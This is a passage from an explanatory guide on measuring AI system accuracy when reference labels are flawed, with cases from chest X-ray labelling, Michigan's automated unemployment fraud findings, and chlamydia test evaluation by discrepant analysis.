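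When a finding is rare, even a low false-positive rate can make many of its labels wrong, as a test of the NIH software on annotated reports shows. People had marked pneumonia in 40 of the 2,435 reports. The software found 93% of them, or about 37, and its precision of 66% implies about 19 false alarms among the other 2,395 reports. That is a false-positive rate of 0.8%, but a third of the software's pneumonia labels were wrong. The estimate is rough because there were only 40 cases. These findings are also rare in ChestX-ray14, where the software marked pneumonia in 1.2% of images and hernia in 0.2%.

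### Language models as the labellers

Large language models are replacing the older programs. *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Mukherjee and Summers, 2024) describes how the NIH group that made the original collection relabelled its images with a language model. Companies also use such labels to check products. Radiology Partners uses language models to extract findings from reports and compares them with the output of image-reading AI, according to Radiology Business' *How Radiology Partners is using large language models to monitor AI deployment*.

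Chavoshi and colleagues, whose simulation of a perfect model was described earlier, also simulated imperfect models in their 2026 radiology journal paper. Suppose a model has 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, and 10% of patients have the disease. The language model that extracts the labels correctly identifies 90% of patients with the disease and wrongly labels 5% of those without it as positive. Depending on how the two models' errors overlap, the first model's measured sensitivity can be anywhere from 63% to 100%. If the errors are independent, it should be about 65%.

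The simulated errors were independent, and the team concluded that scores against such labels tend to be too low. But the 100% at the top is what a model would get by repeating every one of the labeller's false positives. A model trained on labels from the same labeller could land well above 65%, and its score might then look about right or too high. (The paper's abstract wrongly attributes the perfect model's 53% to a false-positive rate of 5%, which would give 69%.)

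When a condition is common, missed cases distort the measured false alarm rate. If 90% of patients are ill and the labels miss 10% of them, about 47% of the patients labeled healthy are actually sick, and a perfect model appears to raise false alarms on all of them. Chavoshi and colleagues therefore recommend prompts that avoid false positives when a finding is rare and prompts that avoid misses when it is common. This reduces the distortion, but a prompt that avoids false positives may keep only the cases that reports describe most plainly. If those are also the easiest to see, the model's score will be too high.

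Language models read reports well. Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 relabel 24,434 reports from CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans. Its labels matched 96.4% of the existing ones. For lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), they matched only 79.4%, partly because some existing labels were based on reports that mentioned only small nodes. Radiologists reviewed a sample of 99 lymphadenopathy disagreements and sided with GPT-5.4 in 91.

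A sample of disagreements can't give the overall accuracy, so the team also had radiologists annotate 100 randomly chosen reports. The old labels had an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) of 93.8%, compared with 95.1% for GPT-5.4 and 96.0% for a majority vote of three language models. These gains are modest, and 100 reports is a small sample for measuring them.

The radiologists in that study judged the text of the reports, not the scans, as Yamagishi and colleagues point out. Better extraction makes labels match the reports more closely, but it doesn't correct mismatches between the reports and the images. In the Cambridge data, those mismatches are the larger problem. Fytas and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.80 to 0.94 when two radiologists labelled the same reports,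 but at most 0.55 between report labels and image labels. For consolidation, the radiologists agreed almost perfectly about what the reports said (0.94), but those labels agreed only weakly with the image labels (0.22), and a language model that extracted consolidation flawlessly would have the same problem.

The labels extracted from a report can depend on which section is used. When researchers separately labelled the detailed findings and the summary of each report in a public collection from Boston, agreement between the two sets of labels was low, with an average kappa of only 0.31.

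For a few findings, software can check the label against a measurement of the image. Li, Dere and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance Analysis Between Automated Cardiothoracic Ratio Measurements and NLP-Extracted Cardiomegaly Labels*, measured the width of the heart relative to the chest on 246,904 X-rays and compared it with labels for an enlarged heart that an older program and a language model had extracted from the reports. The measurement can also be wrong, but it doesn't depend on software reading the report correctly.

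### High scores and disappointing tools

Labels from experts don't guarantee a good reference either. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really 'True'?*, observed managers at a major US hospital as they evaluated five machine-learning tools. All five had high reported accuracy against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them. Their summary for managers, *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* in MIT Sloan Management Review, adds that several did extremely poorly in their pilots during the 11-month study.

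The managers looked for a reason and began to question the labels. Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish "know-what", the answer an expert writes down, from "know-how", what the expert does to reach a judgement when the answer is uncertain. The labels recorded only the know-what. In the Cambridge study, for example, radiologists disagreed far more when they had to label an X-ray without the patient's history.

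This was a field study of one hospital, so it can't establish how much of the shortfall in performance came from the labels. Tools also do worse when the patients or scanners differ from those they were trained on. But the study shows that a high score against expert labels was a poor guide to how five real products would perform.

### Volume helps training but not testing

The argument for extracted labels is that a model can learn more from many imperfect labels than from a few perfect ones. Radiologists can't label hundreds of thousands of X-rays by hand, and a model can learn despite a fair amount of random error. If a random 10% of labels are flipped in each direction, the difference between the labels of ill-looking and healthy-looking images shrinks to 80% of its true size, and a model needs roughly 1/0.8², or 1.6, times as many images to learn it equally well. With 20% flipped, it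 needs about 2.8 times as many. Software can label far more images than that. Rafferty and Rajan, who criticize these datasets, accept that the noise is tolerable for training.

There is good evidence for this view. The CheXpert model learned from extracted labels and still did well against a panel of radiologists. Almost all the models that Fytas and colleagues tested had also learned from report labels, yet for consolidation they scored higher on average against the image labels than against the report labels. They had apparently learned a good deal about what is visible in an X-ray, not just reporting habits.

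More training images can make up for label errors only if the errors are random. If the software always confuses subcutaneous emphysema with the lung disease emphysema, more images won't teach a model to tell them apart.

Adding more data doesn't correct for label errors in a test set, even when the errors are random. A model in training can average over errors, but in a test each one counts against the model. In the 2% example, a perfect reader's measured sensitivity is about 50% whether the test has 10,000 patients or a million, and the larger test only makes that wrong estimate more precise.

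Bad test labels can also hide the harm done by bad training labels. *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning* describes an experiment with models that draw boxes around tartar on dental X-rays, in which the researchers made the labeled boxes consistently too large or too small. A model trained on oversized boxes will tend to draw oversized boxes, which will match a test set with the same fault.

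A test set can be much smaller than a training set, which makes it practical to have radiologists read it. With 100 truly ill patients, an evaluator can measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about six percentage points. At 2% prevalence, though, radiologists would have to read about 5,000 randomly chosen X-rays to find 100 ill patients. They would have fewer to read if they saw only the images that the software marked positive, but the test would then leave out every patient whose disease the software missed.

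## Michigan's unemployment fraud findings and how a sample of records is judged again

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system decide which people claiming benefits had committed fraud. Agency staff later reviewed more than 60,000 of those findings and overturned 70%.

Michigan therefore has an error rate for its old records, unlike most owners of faulty records. The rate is hard to interpret, since the agency overturned many findings only because nobody could prove them.

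### How the system issued a fraud finding

The agency's system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), followed "logic trees", chains of fixed rules that the agency had written. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the system in detail in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a ruling in a lawsuit by five people whom the agency had accused.

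MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had told the agency. When the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who received their mail online had 10 days to answer, and the rest had 14. If no answer arrived in time, MiDAS issued a finding that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. MiDAS had no way to assess intent, which fraud requires, and some of the multiple-choice answers led to a fraud finding even if the claimant indicated that the mistake was unintentional.

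The agency then demanded the overpaid benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. Patti Jo Cahoo, who never answered a questionnaire posted to her online account, received a bill for $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. If a claimant neither appealed nor paid, the state could take the claimant's tax refunds and part of their wages.

Some of the mismatches came from how MiDAS calculated weekly earnings. A claimant's eligibility depends on what she earned in each week, but employers often reported wages for a whole quarter. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst.*, MiDAS averaged the quarter's pay and assigned the average to every week. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for four weeks, loses her job, and truthfully reports no earnings for the other nine weeks of the quarter. MiDAS would divide her $5,200 by 13 and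 record earnings of $400 for every week, making her truthful reports look false.

Other findings came from missing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a 2017 Detroit Free Press investigation, describes records that the agency lost or damaged when it moved them from a 30-year-old mainframe into MiDAS. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, correctly reported that he had quit his job, and the agency denied him benefits for that reason. MiDAS still produced a fraud finding against him, which the agency's representative disavowed at the hearing. MiDAS also couldn't read documents that claimants faxed, because staff stored the scans in a separate system.

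These are systematic errors. The averaging rule affected every seasonal or newly laid-off worker whose employer reported only quarterly pay.

### The reviews

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. Its director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, ordered this after staff warned her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. That November the U.S. Department of Labor formally concluded that the practice had broken federal rules.

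The agency then reviewed old cases in stages, starting with those the computer had decided alone. By late 2016 it had reviewed 22,427 of these and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). It then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 staff had reviewed 14,454 of these, upheld 7,582 and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

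The final totals came out that August, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Stage | Cases reviewed | Findings overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2016, computer-decided | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017, some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, computer-decided | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
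| August 2017, all cases | 62,784 | 70% |

SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports 43,928 overturned findings, excluding 4,955 cases already resolved on appeal.

The group sizes changed between May and August, and the agency's August announcement doesn't explain why. If the 40,195 computer-decided cases include the 22,427 from 2016, the agency overturned only about 74% of the other 17,768. The 93% rate would then apply only to the cases that staff reviewed first. The agency may also have moved some cases from one group to the other. Its files didn't make it obvious whether a person or the computer had decided a case. An agency witness credited the decision in one plaintiff's case to an examiner, although the file showed the word "batch", which marks an automatic step, beside each stage.

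The Michigan Court of Appeals' *Scott v Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity/Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023) quotes a federal ruling that credits the review to the state's Auditor General, but the agency did the review itself, with the Department of Labor. The ruling also calls the overturned findings "false-positives". The 93% figure is the share of fraud findings that were overturned, not the false-positive rate, which is the share of honest claims wrongly found to be fraudulent. If MiDAS had checked a million honest claims, 20,965 wrong findings would be a false-positive rate of about 2%.

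### What it meant to overturn a finding

In May 2017 the agency listed the reasons for the 6,872 reversals among cases with staff involvement. In 72% of them, the original finding rested on averaged quarterly wages, which the Department of Labor no longer allowed as proof. Staff overturned these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and the agency said employers often didn't cooperate. In another 15%, staff reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, the agency already had the information, but it had arrived after the decision. In 5% there had been no overpayment, and in the last 0.5% the state's hearing office had sent the case back.

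In the averaged-wage cases, the woman who earned $5,200 in four weeks and then lost her job has the same quarterly total as someone who earned $400 a week for all 13 weeks and hid it. Nobody can tell them apart without weekly figures, so the agency had to clear both. That is the right legal result, but it doesn't show that both were honest.

In August the agency said that in most reversals across the whole review, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. This fits the May figures because the averaged-wage reversals reported then make up only about 11% of the final 43,928. But intent is hard to judge from a file years later. Kristen Mendyk, another of the plaintiffs, conceded that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. Earlier, during her bankruptcy, she had signed a court settlement admitting fraud. A reviewer could confirm from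 the paperwork that the figure was wrong but might never be sure why she gave it.

### A third answer for cases nobody can settle

Reviewers who may answer only "fraud" or "not fraud" have to guess in cases like these, or follow a rule that amounts to guessing. Allowing a third answer, "cannot be determined", keeps those guesses out of the count. Evaluators can then report accuracy as a range, with every undetermined case counted as an error at the low end and as correct at the high end.

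For the 14,454 cases reviewed by May 2017, suppose every averaged-wage reversal is undetermined. (A few may not have been, since some employers may have sent weekly figures that cleared the claimant.)

| Result of review | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud finding upheld | 7,582 | 52.5% |
| Cannot be determined | about 4,950 | 34% |
| Fraud finding wrong | about 1,920 | 13% |

Between 13% and 47.5% of the original findings were therefore wrong about what the claimant had done. The agency published only the upper figure.

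Suppose a new AI system judges 200 randomly chosen cases from this group. About 68 would be undetermined, leaving 132 with a known answer, and the system gets 120 of those right. Dropping the undetermined cases gives an accuracy of 91%. But accuracy across all 200 could be as low as 60%, if the system is wrong in all 68 undetermined cases, or as high as 94%, if it is right in all of them. It is 91% only if the system does as well on the undetermined cases as on the others. That seems unlikely, because cases with missing evidence are probably harder.

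More cases won't narrow this range, because it comes from missing evidence rather than chance. Only better evidence, such as weekly payroll records, will. With 200 files, chance adds a few points at each end, so the system's accuracy could be anywhere from about 53% to 97%.

The range applies to whether the claimant committed fraud. Whether the agency was entitled to find fraud is a separate question that can usually be answered even when the facts are lost. An agency shouldn't find fraud it can't prove, so every unproven finding was wrong, and 47.5% is a fair error rate for the agency's decisions. Evaluators should choose between the two questions before anyone opens a file. If a system issues findings, they should judge whether the evidence supports them. The range is needed when a system picks cases for investigators, because it should then be judged on whether the people it picks really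 committed fraud.

A reasonable objection to the third answer is that it leaves people under suspicion after the state has failed to prove its case. Evaluators should therefore record the answer only in their own data, where it describes how much they know. The claimant's file should show that the agency overturned the finding.

### Why appeals give a poor estimate

Before the full review, the best evidence about MiDAS came from people who had appealed. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported the Auditor General's finding that judges had upheld the agency in only 8% of fraud cases. The other 92% included cases that judges had dismissed, modified or sent back, so it wasn't a count of innocent people. FOX 17 (2015) reported that agency staff had taken back thousands of cases awaiting hearings, reviewed 7,328 and confirmed fraud in 582, also 8%.

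The error rate among appealed cases did not hold for everyone who was flagged. On 5 May 2016, WDET's *Levin* (2016) reported that the computer had been wrong in more than 90% of the cases that people had appealed. A day later, WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* (2016) applied that rate to all roughly 30,000 people flagged and reported that almost all of them were innocent. A full review later showed that 70% of the findings nobody had appealed were also wrong, though many of the people wrongly accused of fraud had still been overpaid.

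Appeals made up only about 7% of the cases in the final count. If 92% of the appealed findings had been wrong and nobody had checked the rest, the error rate for all findings could have been anywhere from 7% to 99%.

People with payslips, free time and an adviser are more likely to appeal, which raises the error rate among appealed findings relative to all findings. But MiDAS found fraud by default against people who didn't answer its letters, and people who never heard about a finding couldn't appeal it, which lowers that rate. Nobody could have known in advance which effect was stronger.

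In Michigan, the notices kept people from appealing. The agency sent Lillian Scott six documents on the same day under four case numbers. The fraud notice accused her of intentionally misleading the agency without explaining what she had said or done. She missed the deadline, and the agency began taking her tax refunds and wages. In 2023, nine years after the agency issued the notice, the Michigan Court of Appeals ruled it inadequate and gave her 30 days to seek a review. The same court had already held two of the other findings against her invalid because the agency had skipped a required step, so a finding can also be overturned without anyone deciding whether the claimant was honest.

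Complaints have similar problems. A public servant underpaid by Phoenix has good reason to complain, while one who is overpaid may not notice. And nobody appeals when a system misses a fraud, so appeals can't reveal that kind of error.

Appeals are still useful for discovering what kinds of errors a system makes, but they can't show how common those errors are. Judges' decisions pointed to the missing data in the spring of 2014, more than a year before the agency stopped the automatic findings.

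### Drawing the sample

The agency had to review every case, because each person it had wrongly accused was owed a decision and perhaps a refund. An evaluator who only wants to know how often the records are wrong can judge a few hundred, but how the evaluator chooses them matters.

The evaluator has to use a random number generator to pick files from a complete list, rather than taking files that are easy to find, so that every file has a known chance of selection. When the list contains groups that probably have different error rates, the evaluator draws separately from each group, or stratum, to guarantee enough files from each.

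Suppose the agency had drawn 200 files from the 22,427 computer-decided cases and 200 from the 28,000 with some staff involvement, and had found errors at the rates in its own reviews. Each sampled file would represent 1/200 of its group, which is about 112 cases in the first group and 140 in the second.

| | Computer-decided | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Files in the group | 22,427 | 28,000 |
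| Files drawn | 200 | 200 |
| Files that each one stands for | 112 | 140 |
| Findings overturned in the sample | 187 | 95 |
| Estimated findings overturned in the group | 20,970 | 13,300 |

The estimate for both groups together is 34,270 of 50,427, or 68%. Dividing the 282 overturned findings by 400 gives 70.5%, which is a little too high because the sample has a larger share of computer-decided cases than the full list.

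A different draw would give a slightly different answer. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated draws, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. If W is a group's share of all the files, p its error rate and n the number of files drawn from it, the margin on each side is

1.96 × √(W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The margin of error here is 1.96 × √(0.445² × 0.935 × 0.065/200 + 0.555² × 0.475 × 0.525/200), or about 0.041, so the error rate is 68%, give or take 4 points. The rate is 93.5%, give or take 3.4 points, for the computer-decided cases and 47.5%, give or take 6.9 points, for the others.

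Most of the uncertainty comes from the group with staff involvement, where the error rate is close to half. Shifting files to that group, for a split of 113 and 287, would cut the overall margin only to 3.8 points. A margin of 2 points would take about 1,700 files, divided equally between the two groups. The size of the full list hardly matters, and a sample of 200 files would measure the error rate of a group of two million about as well.

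Very small samples leave a lot of doubt about the true error rate. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that a later state audit found the agency had set penalties wrongly, or failed to set them, in 84% of 25 fraud cases. If the auditors drew those cases at random, the true rate could be from about 65% to 94%. The audit still showed that the problem was serious, but a repeat audit that found 70% wouldn't be evidence of improvement.

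Random selection also keeps the overall estimate sound when an evaluator puts some computer-decided cases in the wrong group, because each file still has a known chance of selection. Such mistakes do make the figures for the separate groups less meaningful.

The same 400 files can be used to test a new AI system. Suppose it also finds fraud in 28 of the 187 computer-decided cases that reviewers overturned, and in 38 of the 95 other overturned cases. Each file in the first group represents about 112 cases in the full list, and each in the second about 140, so the system would repeat about 28 × 112 + 38 × 140, or 8,460, of the 34,270 wrong findings. Its repeated-error rate is about 25%.

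The agency found fraud in all of these cases, so they can't show how much fraud MiDAS missed. Measuring that would take a separate, large sample of claims with no fraud finding. If reviewers judged 200 such claims and found no fraud, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Among a million claims, that would be 15,000 missed frauds, compared with the 18,856 fraud findings that the agency upheld.

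### Judging the files

Reviewers need a written standard before they start. For unemployment fraud, they would have to decide whether the agency overpaid the claimant in a particular week, whether the claimant gave false information, and whether the claimant knew it was false. The standard would define what counts as evidence for each. A standard that accepted an unanswered questionnaire as proof of intent would reproduce MiDAS's findings almost exactly. The agency's staff had in effect used such a standard, because they decided cases with the same logic trees as the software. This may partly explain why so many findings with staff involvement also failed.

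The reviewers should see all of the claimant's documents, because a single notice may be meaningless by itself. The reason for the finding against Scott appeared, if anywhere, in a notice with a different case number. If a document no longer exists, the file has to stay in the sample, marked "cannot be determined", because replacing it with a complete file would bias the sample towards well-documented cases. Missing documents would be a frequent problem in Michigan, where a consultant warned in a 2014 report that the source documents for cases from the old mainframe were often gone.

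Reviewers shouldn't see the old finding. Michigan's reviewers were agency employees who knew that every file contained a fraud finding, and that knowledge could have influenced them either way. The agency's fund for penalties and interest had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*, and this gave reviewers a reason to uphold findings. By then a congressman and the press were calling the findings an outrage, which gave reviewers a reason to overturn them. Removing the notices and penalty entries from the files wouldn't be enough, because a reviewer who knows how the evaluator chose the files can guess that each one contained a fraud finding. The evaluator should also mix in claims without a fraud finding, which are needed anyway to test for missed fraud.

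The AI system's answer has to stay hidden from reviewers for the same reason. A reviewer who has seen it will tend to look for evidence that supports it, and the system's score will be too high. Some evaluators save money by asking for a second judgement only where the system and the record disagree, which causes a different bias, discussed in a later section.

Two people should judge each file without consulting each other, and a third should settle the disagreements. If each reviewer is wrong in 5% of the files that have a yes-or-no answer, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 9.5% of those files and both be wrong on 0.25%. If the third reviewer is equally good, about 0.7% of the final answers will be wrong. The real figure will be higher, because reviewers who work for the same agency and had the same training won't make independent errors. In some fields, even experts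 disagree on far more than 9.5% of cases. Double review of 400 files takes 800 readings plus a third reading of each disputed file, which is far less work than the 62,784 cases the agency went through.

The margin of 4 points doesn't include any of these problems, because it measures only the luck of the draw.

### After MiDAS

MiDAS stayed in use for another decade, but from August 2015 trained staff made the fraud decisions. The state later banned findings based solely on a computer-identified mismatch. In January 2024 a Michigan court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people whom the agency had falsely accused (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

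The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace aging computer system* (2022) announced a replacement for MiDAS, later called MiUI. The part for employers' taxes opened in February 2026. Briscoe's *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon* (2026) reports that the agency closed for a week in early November to move claimants' current and historical records into the new system. The rest of MiUI opened on 9 November, and claimants' old MiDAS website is now permanently offline. Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026) reports that the agency described the new system as having robust anti-fraud capabilities, but doesn't explain how they work or whether they use AI.

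The old records have therefore moved to a new system for the second time. The first move, in 2013, lost some of the documents that would have cleared people. It is unclear from the two news reports whether the transferred histories mark the 43,928 overturned findings as overturned, or give the reason. That information would matter a great deal to anyone who later trained or tested a fraud detector on the records. A finding the agency overturned because the claimant was honest, one it overturned because an employer never sent weekly figures, and one it upheld need three different labels, but a file that keeps only the original finding gives them all the same one.

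The move to MiUI is also creating records that could be misleading. The agency warned that some people would receive notices that they had confirmed their eligibility for benefits too late, because of the shutdown or MiUI's requirement to certify every week instead of every two weeks. It expects to decide in most cases that the person wasn't late or had a good reason. Unless the agency stores that decision with the notice, those people's files will wrongly show a lapse.

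## Chlamydia tests and the error of checking only the disagreements

Judging a random sample of files takes a lot of expert time, much of it spent on cases where the new system and the record agree. An evaluator could save that time by judging only the cases where they differ. Medical laboratories did this in the 1990s when evaluating new chlamydia tests. The tests' scores tended to be too high, and researchers argued for years about how much that mattered.

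### How discrepant analysis works

The new tests copied any chlamydia DNA in a patient's sample until there was enough to detect. Evaluators scored them against cell culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from the sample. Culture almost never gives a false positive, but it misses many infections. When a DNA test found an infection that culture had missed, evaluators counted that as a false positive, so a test that detected more infections could appear less accurate.

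Most evaluators turned to discrepant analysis, which Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, described as widely used. For chlamydia it usually went like this:

1. Run the DNA test and culture on every sample.
2. Pick out the samples that are positive on the DNA test and negative on culture. (Some evaluators also pick out the reverse.)
3. Run another test on those samples.
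4. If it confirms the DNA test, reclassify the person as infected.
5. Recalculate the DNA test's sensitivity and false-positive rate from the revised list.

Nobody retests the samples on which the DNA test and culture agree. The evaluator assumes that both are right.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are infected. Culture finds 70 of them and gives no false positives. The DNA test finds 90 and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 uninfected people. If the two tests miss infections independently, the DNA test finds 27 of the 30 infections that culture missed, and both tests miss the other 3. Suppose also that the retest is always correct.

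| | Scored against culture | After discrepant analysis | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 63 of 70 (90.0%) | 90 of 97 (92.8%) | 90 of 100 (90.0%) |
| False-positive rate | 36 of 930 (3.9%) | 9 of 903 (1.0%) | 9 of 900 (1.0%) |

The retest corrects the false-positive rate, which looked four times too high when measured against culture. But it raises the estimated sensitivity above its true value, because the three infections that both tests missed count as correct negatives.

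### Hadgu's criticism and the defence

Alula Hadgu, a statistician at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, argued in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (Lancet, 1996) that the method overstates both sensitivity and specificity (100% minus the false-positive rate), even when a perfect test resolves the disagreements. Schachter, Stamm and Quinn replied in the same journal that year with *Discrepant analysis and screening for Chlamydia trachomatis*. The epidemiologist William Miller made criticisms similar to Hadgu's in 1998.

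Green, Black and Johnson gave the most careful defence of discrepant analysis in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*. They compared its bias with that of culture alone, under conditions typical of a chlamydia evaluation. For specificity, the bias from discrepant analysis was small and generally less than that from culture, as in the table above.

They were less reassuring about sensitivity, which depended heavily on whether culture's specificity was exactly 100% or slightly lower. If culture wrongly marks 1% of the 900 healthy people as infected, that adds 9 people to the list of infections. The DNA test correctly reports nearly all of them as negative, but nobody retests them, because the procedure retests only DNA-positive samples. The DNA test's sensitivity then appears to be 90 of 106, or 85%, which is too low.

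Hadgu answered in a later article, *Discrepant analysis*, that the conclusions about specificity were wrong. Using a typical example from the published literature, he showed that the method could overstate both sensitivity and specificity enough to matter in a clinic. He also objected on principle to letting a new test help decide who is truly infected, since evaluators judge the test against that decision.

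Both sides can be right, because the size of the bias depends on how often the tests make the same mistake. Green and colleagues' case for specificity is strong when culture raises almost no false alarms and the retest is reliable, but weaker when the retest is another DNA test. If contamination caused the 9 false alarms and the second DNA test confirmed 6 of them, the measured false-positive rate would be 0.3% instead of 1%. In a clinic where 2% of people are infected, doctors would then expect about 3 false alarms for every 18 infections found, when the actual number would be about 10.

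Hadgu's argument about sensitivity is strongest when some infections are hard for both tests to detect, for example because the swab picked up too few bacteria. Suppose the DNA test finds 68 of the 70 infections that culture found but only 12 of the 30 that culture missed. Its true sensitivity is 80%. Discrepant analysis would estimate it as 80 of 82, or 98%.

Published figures may still carry this bias. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, a later review of chlamydia and gonorrhoea tests on vaginal samples, warns that discrepant analysis may have inflated the estimates in the studies it covers.

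### How the FDA settled it

In 1998 the FDA asked four of its advisory panels how manufacturers should handle disagreements between tests. It published draft guidance in 2003 and the final version in 2007. The final version agrees with Hadgu and calls checking only the disagreements "a more complicated wrong solution".

The FDA's example has 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition. The new test and an older method agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. An accurate third test on the 9 disagreements matches the new test 8 times, and revising the older method's results in those 8 cases raises the agreement to 219 of 220, or 99.5%. But the new test and the older method are both wrong in 7 of the 211 agreements, and in 6 of those 7 both miss the condition. The new test's sensitivity then appears to be 45 of 46, or 98%, but is really 44 of 51, or 86%.

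Revising the answers this way can't lower the score, because only the disagreements are retested and a retest can turn them into agreements. The FDA notes that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would raise the score. With the 9 disagreements here, that would bring agreement to about 98% on average.

The FDA therefore accepts an estimate of accuracy only if the retest is a reference standard, meaning the best available method, and the evaluator applies it to at least some of the agreements. For example, an evaluator can retest all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, then correct for the uneven sampling. Manufacturers can still retest only the disagreements, but they should report those results separately and leave the original table unchanged. The next section covers the statistical models that evaluators sometimes use when they lack a trustworthy retest.

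The guidance isn't binding, and practice still varies. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* retested disagreements but didn't use the results to recalculate the panel's performance. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* retested 62 disagreements, could not resolve 34 of them, and reported that agreement on positive results had "improved" to 95.3%.

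### The same error with an AI system

Culture and DNA tests work in different ways, which limits how many mistakes they share. An AI system that was trained on the old records, or takes its facts from them, can share far more mistakes with those records.

Suppose an AI system answers a yes-or-no question in 10,000 past cases, and 3,000 of the records are wrong. The system repeats 1,500 of these errors and answers the other 1,500 cases correctly. It also makes a mistake in 500 cases where the record is right.

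| | Record right | Record wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agrees with the record | 6,500 | 1,500 | 8,000 |
| AI disagrees with the record | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |

The AI is right in the 6,500 cases where it agrees with a correct record and the 1,500 where it disagrees with a wrong one, so its accuracy is 80%.

Reviewers now judge the 2,000 disagreements without error and find that the AI was right in 1,500 of them. The evaluator adds those to the 8,000 agreements and reports 95% accuracy. The report shows 500 errors when there are really 2,000, because the other 1,500 are among the agreements, which nobody reviewed.

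The raw agreement rate of 80% was correct only by luck, because the AI repeated exactly half of the old errors. The evaluator paid for 2,000 expert judgements and got a worse estimate than the raw rate.

The overstatement equals the share of cases in which the AI and the record are wrong together. If m is the repeated-error rate and r is the share of records that are right,

score after reviewing disagreements = accuracy + m(1 − r)

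Here m is 0.5 and r is 0.7, so the score is 15 points too high. An exact copy of the old system would have no disagreements to review, so it would keep its score of 100%.

The method can also rank a less accurate system above a more accurate one. Suppose a second system repeats only 300 of the old errors and makes mistakes in 900 cases where the record is right. Its true accuracy is 88%, but the method gives it 91%, below the first system's 95%. Reviewing it also takes more work, because it disagrees with the records 3,600 times.

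Checking a small sample of the agreements reveals the problem. Of the 8,000 agreements, 1,500 are shared errors, so a random 200 would include about 37. Applying that 18.5% rate to all the agreements gives an estimate of about 1,480 shared errors and an accuracy of about 80%. Even 20 random agreements would be enough for a warning, since the chance that all of them would be right is less than 2%.

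Reviewers can also judge a random sample of the disagreements instead of all of them. With the method used for the Michigan files, judging all 2,000 disagreements and 200 agreements gives the accuracy to within about 4.3 percentage points, while judging 200 of each gives it to within about 4.5. The extra 1,800 judgements barely improve the estimate because most of the uncertainty comes from the agreements.

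### What disagreements are good for

Those 1,800 judgements may still be worth making for other reasons. Disagreement analysis, which examines cases where a system and the records differ to find out which is wrong, is useful as long as nobody turns the result into an accuracy score.

Reviewing disagreements is probably most useful for finding the old system's faulty rules. If reviewers sort the 1,500 records that the AI corrected and find that 1,100 involve wages averaged over a quarter, as in Michigan, they have found a faulty rule. They can then pull every record the rule produced, including those the AI agreed with. This can reveal errors that the AI and the old system share, which a review of individual disagreements would miss.

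Disagreements are also the best place to start when the aim is to repair records. In the example, 75% of the disagreements involve a wrong record, compared with 19% of the agreements.

The repaired records are a poor test of the AI that was used to find the errors, though. After reviewers fix the 1,500 wrong records among the disagreements, 85% of the records are right, and the AI makes the same errors as the 1,500 records that are still wrong. A perfect system would score 85% against the repaired records, while the AI, which is right 80% of the time, would score 95%. Any later comparison of products using these records would favour the one that had helped to repair them.

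Disagreements can also show which of two systems is more accurate on the same cases. When two systems give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases don't affect the difference in their accuracy. In the example, the AI is right and the record wrong in 1,500 cases, and the record is right and the AI wrong in 500. The AI is therefore right in 1,000 more of the 10,000 cases than the old system, a difference of 10 percentage points. An agency could decide to replace the old system on that evidence alone. To compare two new systems, reviewers would judge the cases where the two disagree, regardless of the record.

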